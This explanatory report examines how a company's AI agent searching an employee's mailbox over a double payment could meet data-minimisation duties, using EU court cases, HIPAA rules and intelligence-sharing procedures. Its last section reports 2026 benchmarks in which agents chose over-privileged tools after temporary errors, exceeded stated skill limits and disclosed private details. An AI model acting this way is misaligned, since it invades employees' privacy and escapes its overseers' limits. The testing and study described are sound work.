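The Court could decide these cases because everyone knew what kind of data was at issue. A judge can decide whether a railway needs a customer's title without looking at any customer's answer. The Latvian tax authority did not know which sellers had evaded tax, but it knew that it wanted details such as vehicle identification numbers. The clerk's mailbox is not divided into fields like these. "Emails with the supplier" describes only who wrote the messages, so one of them may include a remark about somebody's divorce.

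The judgments also come too late to guide a search. The tax authority made its request in August 2018, and the Court ruled three and a half years later. A national court then has to apply the ruling to the facts. Such late review works tolerably well for a railway's booking form, because the form asks every customer the same question and the company can change it. But an agent may make hundreds of different choices in an afternoon, and correcting the system later does not undo what it has already read.

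Still, a court that reviews a decision afterwards can judge it by what was known at the time. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima*, the Court considered whether the legislature had examined other measures before choosing this one. A court could similarly ask what the agent had already tried when it opened the mailbox, and what it had reason to expect there. On that approach, reading the mailbox could have been necessary even if the agent found nothing useful.

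### Justifying a procedure instead of a list

A company might reply that it does not need to show beforehand that each message is necessary, as long as it can show that its search procedure is. The less-intrusive-means test works well on procedures. In the earlier worked example, the company could not defend always opening all three sources, because opening them in order and stopping at the one with the explanation was just as effective, with less than half the privacy loss. Searching only a fixed list, the log and the folder, was even less intrusive, but it sometimes left the manager without an answer, so the company would not have to adopt it under the test.

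The case law offers some support for this reply. The Latvian government lost partly because it could not show that the legislature had considered the alternatives, and a company can avoid that mistake by recording the alternatives it considered. In the same judgment, the Court required laws that interfere with privacy to contain "clear and precise rules" on their scope and application, which a legislator can write without listing every item of data.

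Mikiver and Siitam also read *SS SIA* as combining general rules with specific reasons. In their view, a fairly general law may be enough if the authority gives adequate reasons for each request, and the less detailed the law, the more demanding the duty to give reasons may become. They regret that the Court did not answer more clearly. The finance manager's company could likewise have a general rule that lets agents search business correspondence to explain payments, and require a specific reason before an agent opens each new source.

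A procedural step can make a search necessary only if it filters out unnecessary access. Latvia argued that people could obtain a driver's penalty points only if they knew the driver's identification number. The Court rejected this argument because anyone who knew the number could get the data for reasons unrelated to road safety. Requiring an agent to enter a reason for its search would be equally weak if the system accepted any reason. The procedure also has to keep the search within a suitable scope. Even if the Latvian legislature had compared its options carefully, the law would still have exposed occasional offenders in order to identify persistent ones.

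A more intrusive procedure may also be only slightly more effective. Suppose the log and the folder have failed, and there is a 1% chance that the explanation is in the mailbox. If no less intrusive source offers the same chance, the comparison of means alone would allow the agent to open the mailbox. The worked example ruled out such searches only because it assigned values to an answer and to the clerk's privacy. A court would have to weigh those interests under the third condition of proportionality, with no fixed formula for comparing them.

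The reply is therefore mostly right. A company can probably comply with data minimisation by following a procedure that starts with less intrusive sources, sets limits on time and people, and requires reasons that somebody can reject. An invoice marked "as agreed by email" would be a good reason to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. If that search finds nothing, the company still has to decide whether the agent may open the remaining messages, and the Court's judgments on data minimisation do not give it a threshold.

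## How do courts judge searches through documents nobody has read yet?

European courts allow an authority to demand documents it has never seen if it could reasonably expect, when it asked, that they would help. The authority must describe what it suspects and limit the search, but it does not have to justify each document, and many of those it receives may be irrelevant.

The leading case, *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*, comes from competition law. The European Commission was acting under Regulation 1/2003, which lets it demand information from companies when it investigates cartels and abuses of a dominant position. Data protection rules also applied. The finance manager's company and its agent have no such powers. The company can use the case as a guide to organising a search, but not as permission to carry one out.

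### Three executives and a million documents

The Commission suspected Facebook, now Meta, of using data in ways that harmed competition. *T-451/20* (Alessi, 2026) traces the investigation to complaints and leaked internal documents that the UK Parliament had published. In March 2019 the Commission asked for further internal documents by category. Meta sent only a handful, far fewer than the Commission had expected.

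In November 2019 the Commission changed its method. It gave Meta a list of search terms and told it to supply every document that certain people had written or received in a given period and that contained any of the terms. The two sides argued over the terms for about six months. In May 2020 the Commission adopted a new decision that changed the terms and reduced the number of people whose files Meta had to search from 58 to three. The three were executives, and Meta faced a possible penalty of €8 million a day if it did not comply, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by Meta Platforms Ireland* (2023).

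The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023) reports that the Commission's search terms included "for free", "big question", "shut down" and "not good for us". An executive might use any of these phrases about a rival's product or about a school. Meta said there were 2,500 terms, according to Courthouse News, though PYMNTS later reported a reply that the list was far shorter. Even with only three people's files to search, Meta handed over almost a million documents in August 2020, Alessi notes, while it was still asking the EU's General Court to suspend the request.

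Meta's lawyer Daniel Jowell told the judges that the investigation's vague subject and broad search terms made it "a classic fishing expedition", PYMNTS reported. Lawyers use this phrase for a search that starts without a definite suspicion, in the hope of finding something. Meta also complained that it would have to hand over many irrelevant private documents, according to Alessi.

The General Court dismissed Meta's action in May 2023, in its first ruling on a request that used search terms.

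### What the Commission could suppose when it asked

The General Court considers requested information necessary if the Commission, when it made the request, "could reasonably suppose" that the answer might help to show whether the company broke the rules. The Commission does not have to be certain, and a request is not wrong just because a document later proves useless.

The EU General Court explained its reasons more fully in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), case T-452/20, a twin judgment from the same day on Facebook's Marketplace service. It reasoned that nobody knows the full scope of a request based on search terms until someone has run them, and that the results will inevitably include irrelevant documents. A large number of irrelevant results therefore does not prove that a term is unrelated to the suspicion.

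The Commission still had to defend the terms that Meta challenged, which it did by explaining what it had expected each one to find. In the Marketplace case, one term combined "marketplace" with "insight". The Commission wanted studies of the service, and Meta had already produced seven that compared Marketplace with its rivals, three of them with "insight" in the title. An agent can give similar reasons. If the payment log shows the disputed invoice's number, the agent can search the clerk's mailbox for that number and record that it expects to find messages about the invoice.

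Meta had argued that its examples showed a general problem and that it could not reasonably go through every term. The court refused to assess the list as a whole and examined only the terms Meta had specifically challenged in its application. It treated the others as lawful because acts of EU institutions are presumed valid. The finance manager's company does not benefit from that presumption. Under the GDPR, it must be able to show that it complied, so it needs a reason for every term its agent uses, whether or not the clerk objects.

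The General Court's standard is also fairly easy to meet. In the earlier worked example, opening the mailbox last was worthwhile only if the chance of finding the explanation there was above 37.5%. An agent could reasonably suppose that the mailbox *may* help at much lower odds, even before opening the payment log. The standard settles the moment from which to judge a search, but it does not require the agent to check the log before the mailbox. To require that order, the company still needs the test of less intrusive means.

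### How the required reason changes

When the European Commission requests information from a company, it must describe the suspected infringement precisely enough for a court to judge whether the information is necessary. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request to a cement company because the Commission had described its suspicions in vague and generic terms. The Commission had sent the request more than two years after its first inspections, when it already had enough information to be more specific.

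The same should apply to an agent. "Find out why the supplier was paid twice" is enough reason to open the payment log. By the time the agent asks for the clerk's mailbox, it has read the log and the shared folder, so it should be able to name something in them that suggests the mailbox is relevant. If it can only repeat the manager's question, a reviewer has grounds to refuse.

Meta wanted its own lawyers to remove irrelevant documents before the Commission saw them. The General Court rejected this because a company under investigation could leave out documents that mattered, and nobody could check. A company that let the clerk choose which emails to show the agent would run a similar risk if the clerk had made the mistake. But letting the clerk choose would protect privacy much better, and may be more sensible for an honest error over one invoice.

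### The virtual data room

Meta did win something. In October 2020 the President of the General Court suspended part of the request until the Commission had a separate procedure for documents that contained sensitive personal data and had no link to Meta's business. The Commission had itself suggested such a procedure in May, and it made the procedure part of its decision in December. It works as follows:

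1. Meta identifies the documents and sends them separately from the rest. It may remove names and other identifying details, but the Commission can demand the full version if the investigation requires it.
2. The Commission places the documents in a virtual data room. As few members of the investigating team as possible may enter, and an equal number of Meta's lawyers must be present, in person or online.
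3. The team examines the documents and selects the ones it considers relevant. Meta's lawyers can comment before any of these go into the investigation file.
4. If the lawyers disagree with a choice, they can explain why. If the disagreement continues, Meta can ask a director in the Commission's competition department to settle it.

Only documents that prove relevant end up in the file. Meta complained, correctly, that officials would still look at private papers unrelated to the case. The procedure limits how many people read a document and what happens to it afterwards, but it does not prevent officials from reading it. An official of the department running the investigation also makes the final decision, although Meta could still go to court.

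The first step requires someone who already knows what the documents contain. The EU General Court acknowledged that the Commission cannot check whether Meta has sorted a document correctly until it consults the document, and can only impose a penalty later. The same problem arose in applying contextual integrity to the unopened email. The Commission could leave the sorting to Meta, because Meta held the documents and had lawyers to read them. In the double-payment case, the company that wants to search the mailbox also holds it, so the clerk or another program would have to do the sorting.

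### Emails that mix business and private matters

The clerk's email about sick leave would not have qualified for the data room, because it also lists open invoices, which relate to the company's business. Meta argued that the procedure should cover such mixed documents and gave the General Court three examples from the Marketplace investigation. One was an invitation to a Halloween party, with details of the food and drink. The other two were performance assessments, which mentioned one employee's wish to travel more and a hope that another would get time to rest with family. The court found no special category data in any of them.

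Meta's examples were mild enough that the court did not have to decide what protection a business email needs if it also contains a diagnosis.

The General Court noted that the GDPR permits processing health data for reasons of substantial public interest, under a law that provides suitable safeguards. Enforcing competition law can qualify, but an inquiry into one double payment hardly could, so the finance manager's company should give a mixed email more protection than the Commission gave Meta's. For instance, a program could extract the invoice numbers and pass only those to the agent, although the program would still process the diagnosis.

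### The appeal

Meta appealed both judgments to the Court of Justice of the European Union (C-496/23 P and C-497/23 P). On 26 February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos recommended that the Court dismiss both appeals. An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges. According to the Court's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), Rantos considered that the Commission need not show at this stage that each requested document is relevant, and that necessity and proportionality cannot be assessed by numbers alone.

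Rantos also accepted that the Commission may request mixed documents without using the data room. He noted that those Meta had relied on contained no sensitive data, which again leaves open the harder case of documents that do. The judges began their deliberations after his opinion, and press coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a judgment.

The General Court continued in the same direction on 3 June 2026, when it dismissed challenges by the French media groups Vivendi and Lagardère to binding information requests, as Mondaq's *Procedural themes in EU merger enforcement* reports. The Commission was investigating whether Vivendi had taken control of Lagardère too early. Bird & Bird's *Competitive Edge Newsletter* (2026) concludes that employees' personal devices are now "firmly within the Commission's investigative reach", and that a company cannot defend itself by claiming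 that it has no access to them. This does not set a precedent for an employer's own searches. If the clerk discussed the invoice in private messages, the company's agent gains no right to read them just because the Commission could demand them.

### Foreseeable relevance

Tax law has its own version of the standard. Under an EU directive, member states exchange information that is "foreseeably relevant" to their taxes, and the directive's preamble rules out fishing expeditions. In *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), joined cases C-245/19 and C-246/19, Spain asked Luxembourg for help investigating a taxpayer. Luxembourg ordered a company and a bank to supply information, including contracts, invoices and details of payments and accounts.

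The Court of Justice accepted that the order to the company did not identify each contract or invoice, because an authority that is still investigating cannot be expected to know exactly which documents exist. It was enough that the order named the holder of the information, the taxpayer and the period, and described the documents by person, time and subject in a way that connected them to the investigation. The information must not be "manifestly" without foreseeable relevance, so a court intervenes only in fairly clear cases.

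The finance manager could easily describe her search as covering invoices, payments and related correspondence between the company and this supplier from February to April. That description would be much narrower than the Latvian tax authority's request in *SS SIA*.

The Court also ruled that the holder of the information must be able to challenge the order in court. The taxpayer and other people whose information is in the documents need not be able to challenge it directly, since they can use other remedies. The clerk is in a similar position, except that the company that holds the clerk's emails also wants to read them.

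### A staff register and a private account

In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), case C-268/21, a Swedish construction company sued a customer for payment, and the customer disputed the number of hours worked. The customer asked the court to order production of the company's electronic register of staff on site. Swedish law required the company to keep that register for a different purpose, which was to let the tax authority check for undeclared work.

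The Court of Justice held that the GDPR applies to such an order. Using a tax register as evidence in a dispute over a bill is a new purpose, but a national law on evidence can permit it if the law is necessary and proportionate. The national court must also weigh the interests of the workers listed in the register and consider whether less intrusive evidence, such as the testimony of selected witnesses, would be enough. If it does order production, it may have to replace the names with codes, restrict public access to the file, or forbid the parties from using the data for anything except evidence.

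These measures suit the double-payment search quite well. Suppose the agent wants a staff attendance register to see who was at work when somebody entered the second payment. It needs only one day's entries for the few people who can approve payments, and it may not need their names until it has found a mismatch. But the Swedish court had a law that allowed it to order evidence, and it had a judge to weigh the workers' interests. The manager's company has to rely on the compatibility test and weigh those interests itself.

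In *NTH Haustechnik* (2026), case C-484/24, the dispute over a former employee's eBay account, nobody had limited the company's search beforehand to a period or a set of sales, or protected the unrelated items in the account. A court may still consider the evidence, but that does not make the company's login lawful, so an agent's designer cannot use the ruling to justify a search.

### The parts an agent could follow

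The *Meta* rulings contain five elements that a company could adapt, and the tax and Swedish cases share some of them.

| Element | What the agent or its software can do | What still needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A described suspicion | State what it is trying to explain and what points to the next source | Set the question and reject vague reasons |
| A limited group and period | Block messages outside the permitted names and dates | Decide whose messages belong in the search |
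| Search terms | Propose terms, record what each should find and count the results | Remove terms that are too broad |
| Protected review of sensitive items | Set aside messages that a filter recognises as sensitive | Speak for the people concerned and settle disputes |
| Return of irrelevant items | Delete copies and notes, and discard the context that contains them | Check the deletion and hear complaints |

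An agent can use search terms better than the Commission could. Meta held the documents, so the Commission could not run the terms itself, but software in the clerk's mail system can count the matches before the agent opens any message. Suppose "invoice" appears in 240 of the 600 messages, the supplier's name in 35 and the disputed invoice number in four. The agent should start with the four. If it asks for all 240, a reviewer can see how much broader the request is without reading anyone's mail. The count is only a guide, since four messages can contain more private information than 35.

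Returning irrelevant documents may also work better for agents than for people. The EU General Court pointed out that a company can ask the Commission to return irrelevant documents, and that the Commission must consider the request. An official who has read them will still remember some of what they contain, although professional secrecy forbids officials to disclose confidential information or use it for another purpose. An agent's operator can delete its context and notes, but the agent would then have to continue from a short record of what it had ruled out, and somebody would have to make sure that this record did not mention the diagnosis.

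The lawyers and judges are much harder to replace. Meta had a strong interest in opposing the Commission and enough money to do it. Its lawyers could read the documents before handing them over, sit in the data room in equal numbers with the Commission's staff, and go to court. The executives' friends and relatives, whose messages were among the documents, took no part in the case, but Meta's objections partly protected them. In the double-payment search, the manager, the agent and the holder of the mailbox are all on the same side.

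The company could appoint someone to argue for the clerk, such as its data protection officer or a staff representative. This person would need to see the agent's reasons and be able to stop a search before the agent opens a message. A second language model could raise objections more cheaply, but the company would control that model too, and would still have to decide how to settle disagreements between it and the agent.

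Nobody can do this for every message an agent opens in an afternoon. The Commission used its data room only for documents that were both sensitive and unrelated to business, and the company could likewise send only doubtful messages to the clerk's representative. But it would first need a way to recognise them. A sensitive email with the subject line "next week" would probably go straight to the agent.

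## How is access given to doctors and intelligence analysts, who cannot know in advance what they need?

Hospitals mostly give doctors access by role, often to whole patient records, and check afterwards who opened them. US intelligence agencies let analysts find out that a report exists, but can require them to request its contents. A company can adapt the agencies' method to its AI agent fairly directly. It has much less reason to copy the hospitals' method, which depends on professional discipline and on the patient's own interest in a thorough search.

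### The American minimum necessary standard

The privacy rules under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) set a "minimum necessary" standard. Hospitals, insurers and other organisations covered by the rules must reasonably minimise the health information they use, disclose and request, according to *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Bricker Graydon.

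*Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a regulation published online in the government's eCFR, requires an organisation to identify which classes of staff need health information for their work, which categories each class needs, and under what conditions. A hospital's billing staff, for example, might need the dates of treatment but not a psychiatrist's notes.

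When information passes between organisations, the rules let them handle recurring requests, such as a monthly report to an insurer, under a standard protocol without reviewing each one. For any other request, the organisation must develop criteria and apply them individually. An organisation may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it specifically justifies the whole record as reasonably necessary.

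This distinction suits agents quite well. A monthly comparison of invoice numbers is routine and can follow a fixed protocol. "Find out why the supplier was paid twice" is not routine, so somebody would write criteria beforehand and apply them to each request the agent makes. The clerk's whole mailbox is like an entire medical record, and the chance that one of its 600 messages explains the payment would not justify opening them all.

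The rules are more lenient about who judges the need. An organisation may accept that a request is for the minimum necessary if another organisation covered by the rules made it, or if a public official says that it is, as long as accepting this is reasonable in the circumstances. The requester usually knows the task best, but has little reason to limit the request.

The standard has also been hard to apply. Almost 16 years after the government published the rules, experts told NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises the US health department, that organisations still understood the standard poorly and implemented it inconsistently.

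### Why treatment is exempt

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not apply when one health care provider discloses information to another, or requests it, for treatment. The US Department of Health and Human Services cites this exemption in its guidance page *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of...* to explain why the standard will not hinder necessary exchanges between providers. A law firm quoted in Relias Media's *Some of the regulations bring encouraging news* said providers had "vigorously sought" the freedom to send whole records.

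The standard does apply inside a hospital, but the hospital has a lot of discretion. It may let doctors and nurses see entire records as needed, without a review of each use, if it explicitly states and justifies this in its policies (HHS, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*). HHS reasons that the hospital is in the best position to know which of its staff need access.

Diagnosis is an open-ended search. A doctor diagnosing a rash may need to know about a drug a colleague prescribed last month, or an allergy noted ten years ago. To release only the relevant pages of the patient's record, someone would more or less have to make the diagnosis first. The American rules therefore let the doctor choose which pages to read, and limit who may look and for what purpose.

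But one justification for the exemption is that the patient benefits when the doctor reads thoroughly, and has usually come to the doctor for help. That does not apply to a search of the clerk's mailbox, which benefits the company and harms other people. The company therefore cannot infer from the exemption that a search needs no limits just because its path is unknown.

### Opening a locked record in an emergency

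Some hospitals lock patient records but let staff override the lock, which people often call "breaking the glass". Typically, a doctor with no recorded connection to the patient must enter a reason, and the record then opens immediately. The system logs what she does, and someone later checks whether the reason was good.

With an override, a hospital does not have to predict who will need a record. The override protects patients only if someone actually reviews its use afterwards and staff expect misuse to have consequences. If the lock regularly stops doctors who are treating the patient, they will learn to click through the warning, and reviewers will have too many entries to examine. A hospital should therefore measure both how often staff override the lock and how often reviewers find no good reason for it. A low rate of proven misuse may mean only that reviewers did not look very hard.

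A double payment is rarely an emergency. If the company wants an override anyway, the manager should have to use it herself, under her own name. An override works because whoever opens the record has to answer for it.

### A hospital without a proper log

The European Court of Human Rights' *I v. Finland* (2008) shows what happens when a hospital doesn't adequately restrict or log access to patient records. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU's Court of Justice.

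The applicant was a nurse in the eye clinic of a Finnish public hospital, and another clinic in the same hospital treated her for HIV. In early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis. At the time, hospital staff had free access to the patient register. That summer the hospital restricted her record to the clinic treating her and registered her under a false name.

In 1996 she asked the regional authorities to find out who had read her file. They could not, because the system showed only the five most recent consultations and identified departments instead of people. It deleted this information when the file returned to the archive. The hospital did not start recording every person who opened a file until 1998.

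She sued and lost because the Finnish appeal court, although it believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, found no firm evidence that anyone had consulted her record unlawfully. The European Court of Human Rights objected that this placed the burden of proof on her and overlooked the hospital's poor record keeping. She would have had a better chance if the hospital had restricted access to the staff treating her, or had logged everyone who opened her file. The European court found a violation of her right to respect for private life and awarded her €8,000 for the harm, plus her costs.

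Finland had argued that no hospital could verify each request in advance, because staff often need records urgently. It relied on detailed instructions, the staff's high moral standards and their duty of secrecy. The court answered that a right to claim compensation afterwards is not enough. The law requires "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access".

Taken literally, this would rule out emergency overrides, since any override can be misused. The court's remark that either a restriction or a log would have helped the nurse is more realistic, but it concerns only her chances of proving her case. It is safer for a designer to include both. The company should restrict which messages its agent can open, and record each message it opens, who set the task and why the message was opened. Without such a record, the clerk would have the same difficulty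 as the nurse in proving a case.

### The Swedish fines

Sweden's data protection authority penalised hospitals for how they granted access, without waiting for a case like the nurse's. It audited eight health care providers and fined seven, according to the EDPB's *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data* (2020). The main reason, according to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's own summary, *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*, was that seven providers had not analysed what their staff needed and what risks this created for patients. The eighth had done so, with some shortcomings. Seven also gave users more access than their tasks strictly required.

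In December 2020, the authority set the fines at between SEK 2.5 million and SEK 30 million. The largest, about €2.9 million, went to the hospital company Capio St. Göran, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Capio St. Göran AB*. The providers could still challenge these amounts in court.

*Access authorisation and a needs and risk analysis* (2021), an article by the Swedish law firm Setterwalls, describes the required analysis. The provider determines what its work requires, identifies the risks to patients and adopts measures to reduce them. It then decides who gets access to what, documents the analysis and keeps reviewing the result. Datainspektionen, as the authority was then called, ordered the region of Östergötland to complete this analysis first and then limit each user's access to what that user needed.

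The American rules also require a hospital to justify access to whole records, so the two systems differ less in principle than one might infer from the fines. The Swedish authority insists more firmly on completing the analysis before giving access. In the Capio case, it relied on the GDPR's security and accountability provisions, under which access can be unlawful before anyone misuses it.

Swedish health care law imposes the duty to carry out this analysis, although Setterwalls expects that the duty may spread to other uses of health data. The finance manager's company could do a similar analysis for payment inquiries before it installs an agent. It could compare what such inquiries usually require with the harm to employees, and conclude that the agent should not have standing access to mailboxes. Setterwalls warns that such limits are often difficult and costly to implement in large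 organisations. The analysis also cannot identify which email will matter in a particular search.

### Why intelligence agencies changed their rules

American intelligence agencies, by contrast, shared too little. In January 2000 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did.

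In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission faulted a system that required people to demonstrate a need-to-know before they could receive information, because this assumes somebody can know in advance who will need it. It also noted that experts may never ask the right question unless they can easily discover the clues that prompt it. It proposed that agencies first write each report in its most shareable form, without revealing how they obtained the information. Users could then ask for more detail, and the system would record who had asked.

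In 2005, another official commission went further, arguing that a rigid need-to-know rule is incompatible with a network because the provider of information cannot know for sure when a user needs it. The commission concluded, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information*, that users should have access to everything broadly available on the network at their clearance level, subject to privacy and civil liberties guidelines.

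### Discovery before retrieval

Intelligence Community Directive 501 was more cautious. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, signed it in January 2009, according to Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009). The directive distinguishes discovery (learning that information exists) from retrieval (obtaining its contents). Agencies must make their information discoverable by automated search, but senior officials may exempt items that could expose sources or methods. Analysts have a "responsibility to discover" information that could help their work and a "responsibility to request" it, according to *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, a page from the director's office.

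When the contents are not already available to the analyst, ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) sets out what happens:

1. The analyst finds that an item exists. Discovery alone does not count as a request for its contents.
2. The analyst writes to the item's steward, a senior official at the agency that holds it, and states her role and why her assignment requires the item.
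3. The steward must accept this as proof of need-to-know unless he has specific information to the contrary.
4. If the steward refuses, he has ten business days to explain why in writing. He must give specific facts showing that the risk significantly outweighs the need, or that a legal restriction applies.
5. Review boards from both sides try to settle any dispute, perhaps by releasing an edited version. If they fail, the director decides.

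The deadlines can add up to 40 business days before a dispute reaches the director, although there is a faster route for urgent cases.

The directive did make reports easier to find. According to *Improving Protection While Expanding Access*, analysts could search more than three million intelligence products in one new library, where they had previously needed over 50 websites. This does not show that their analysis improved. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an aircraft approaching Detroit, although his father had warned US embassy officers that he might have become radicalised. According to the Congressional Research Service, some FBI analysts could not access all the relevant reports, and analysts elsewhere failed to connect the reports.

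Wide access also had drawbacks. One soldier was reportedly able to download many thousands of diplomatic cables, which WikiLeaks began to publish in 2010. The military network that carried them had between 400,000 and 500,000 users. Most of the cables did not come from intelligence agencies, and the soldier could open their contents without asking a steward. The leak is therefore evidence against giving everyone access to the contents, but not against letting people discover that an item exists.

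### What an agent could take from both fields

The finance manager's company could separate searching the clerk's mailbox from reading its messages. A search index would show the agent the dates and correspondents of the four messages that contain the disputed invoice number. The agent would then request one of them and explain how it might account for the payment. Someone could refuse the request before the agent read the message, which is an advantage over checking a log afterwards.

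However, an index can itself reveal private information. An entry showing that the clerk wrote to a cancer clinic reveals much of what is in the message. The company can hide subject lines and exclude personal folders, much as the directive exempts sensitive items from discovery, but the agent will then miss any explanation filed in a personal folder.

The presumption in favour of the requester is harder to transfer to an AI agent. An intelligence analyst has passed a background check and can lose her career if she lies about what she needs. An agent risks nothing comparable if it gives a false reason. The steward should therefore have to approve each request for the clerk's mailbox, instead of needing specific facts to refuse it. The payment log is much less sensitive, so the company could keep the presumption there.

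Human access is also naturally limited by reading speed. A person who spends a minute on each message needs ten hours to read the clerk's mailbox, so people rarely read that much out of curiosity. An agent can read the same messages far faster, so the company has to limit how many it may open. An agent also has no licence to lose, so if an audit finds that it read too much, the company has to change its permissions or instructions and hold the people who set them responsible.

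In other ways agents are easier to supervise. A doctor can read a record over a colleague's shoulder without leaving a trace, but an agent reads through tool calls that software can log completely. The agent can also ask permission before every step, whereas busy staff would look for ways around such a rule. But a person has to answer, and someone who receives 40 requests in an afternoon will probably start approving them without reading them. The company could require individual approval only for private mailboxes, or ration access with a budget, as in proposals to give intelligence staff "risk tokens" to spend.

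The steward should also be someone with a reason to refuse access. An intelligence agency's steward has one, because the agency may lose a source if it releases a report. The finance manager has no such reason, so the steward of the mailbox should be whoever the company appoints to argue for the clerk.

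## Can the choice be left to the agent's own judgement?

A company cannot yet rely on an AI agent to limit itself to what its task requires. In tests from 2026, many agents used more powerful tools than they needed or passed private details to the wrong people. Training reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. If companies could rely on an agent's judgement, the finance manager would only have to give hers a broad instruction, and nobody would need to approve its requests for the clerk's mailbox.

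Most of these tests measure which tools an agent chooses or what it discloses. Two measure needless reading directly, but the researchers in both decided beforehand what the agent needed, which nobody can do for an open-ended search.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also lists controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

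Under these rules, the manager's agent might well ask her before it searches the clerk's mailbox. But opening an email changes almost nothing, so the agent could read all 600 messages without causing what most people would call a side effect. Somebody also has to set bounds before the agent can stay within them.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose a weaker tool when it is good enough. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six can complete the task, but three have more power than it requires. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks.

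The weaker tools at first return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and fails if it uses a powerful tool while it still has a weaker one to try. Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In 99 of the scenarios, the powerful tools exposed more data than the task required. These scenarios are close to a test of need-to-know. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 1.0% of them, GPT-5.2 in 10.1% and Qwen3-8B in 54.5%.

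Errors made agents much less careful. GPT-5.2 failed in 53 scenarios, but it chose a powerful tool straight away in only five of them. It first tried one weaker tool in 13 and two in the other 35.

An agent that searches has to recognise that a temporary error is not a reason to use more power. If the agent reads the payment log and finds no explanation, the clerk's mailbox becomes a more likely place to look. A ten-minute outage of the log doesn't make the mailbox any more likely, and an agent that treats both cases as failures might read the clerk's mail because of a server fault.

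Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method for making agents refuse harmful requests. Both then refused far more of these requests, but the failure rate on ToolPrivBench fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. Training that rewarded success with the weaker tools worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

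ToolPrivBench guarantees that a weaker tool can complete the task, so every failure can be attributed to the agent's choice. The manager's agent has no such guarantee, because the log and the shared folder may not contain the explanation. The benchmark's results are therefore better evidence of how agents react to setbacks than of whether they would open the mailbox too soon.

### Showing the agent how powerful its tools are

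An agent may choose badly because it doesn't know which tool has the most power. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models on the same 544 scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the models to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level of power after an error. Each weaker tool failed on the first call and succeeded on the second.

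The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were:

| What the agent received | Powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones | Powerful tool at any point | Success without a powerful tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the agent was more likely to try all three weaker tools first, but it usually still went on to a powerful one when it could have called a weaker tool again. With both the labels and the instruction, the agent succeeded without a powerful tool in about half the scenarios. Labels about response times, which are unrelated to power, did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models.

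Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios when it had neither labels nor the instruction. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That would be a fairly good way to fail in the double-payment case, because the manager could decide what to do next before the agent opened anyone's mail.

The company could label its sources with privacy costs like those in the worked example. This would take little work, but the agent can ignore a label. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels in addition to access controls outside the model.

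### Broad wording and broad skills

Some agents work from skills, written instructions for a type of task that describe its scope and usual tools. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models would choose the least powerful skill that could handle a request. Each model had 20 skills to choose from for email, 20 for online shopping and 20 for file management.

Over 600 requests, the models chose a skill with too much power, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. The rate was 3.3% to 16.7% when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, but 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording suggested a broader scope than the task required. A manager who types "sort out this supplier's payments" may therefore get a much wider search than one who asks why the supplier was paid twice.

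In a second test with 1,543 requests, the researchers assigned each model a skill and asked it to choose tools within that skill's limits. The models failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases, although they were given the limits in plain language. The scoring was strict, since any tool outside the reference set counted as excess, even one with little power. Still, the company should not assume that an agent will obey a written instruction about the mailbox.

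### Passing details to the wrong people

Agents also disclose information they had good reason to read. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in simulated versions of workplace applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, someone in personnel asks the agent to write the hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent finds a background check while gathering material and includes details from it in the message.

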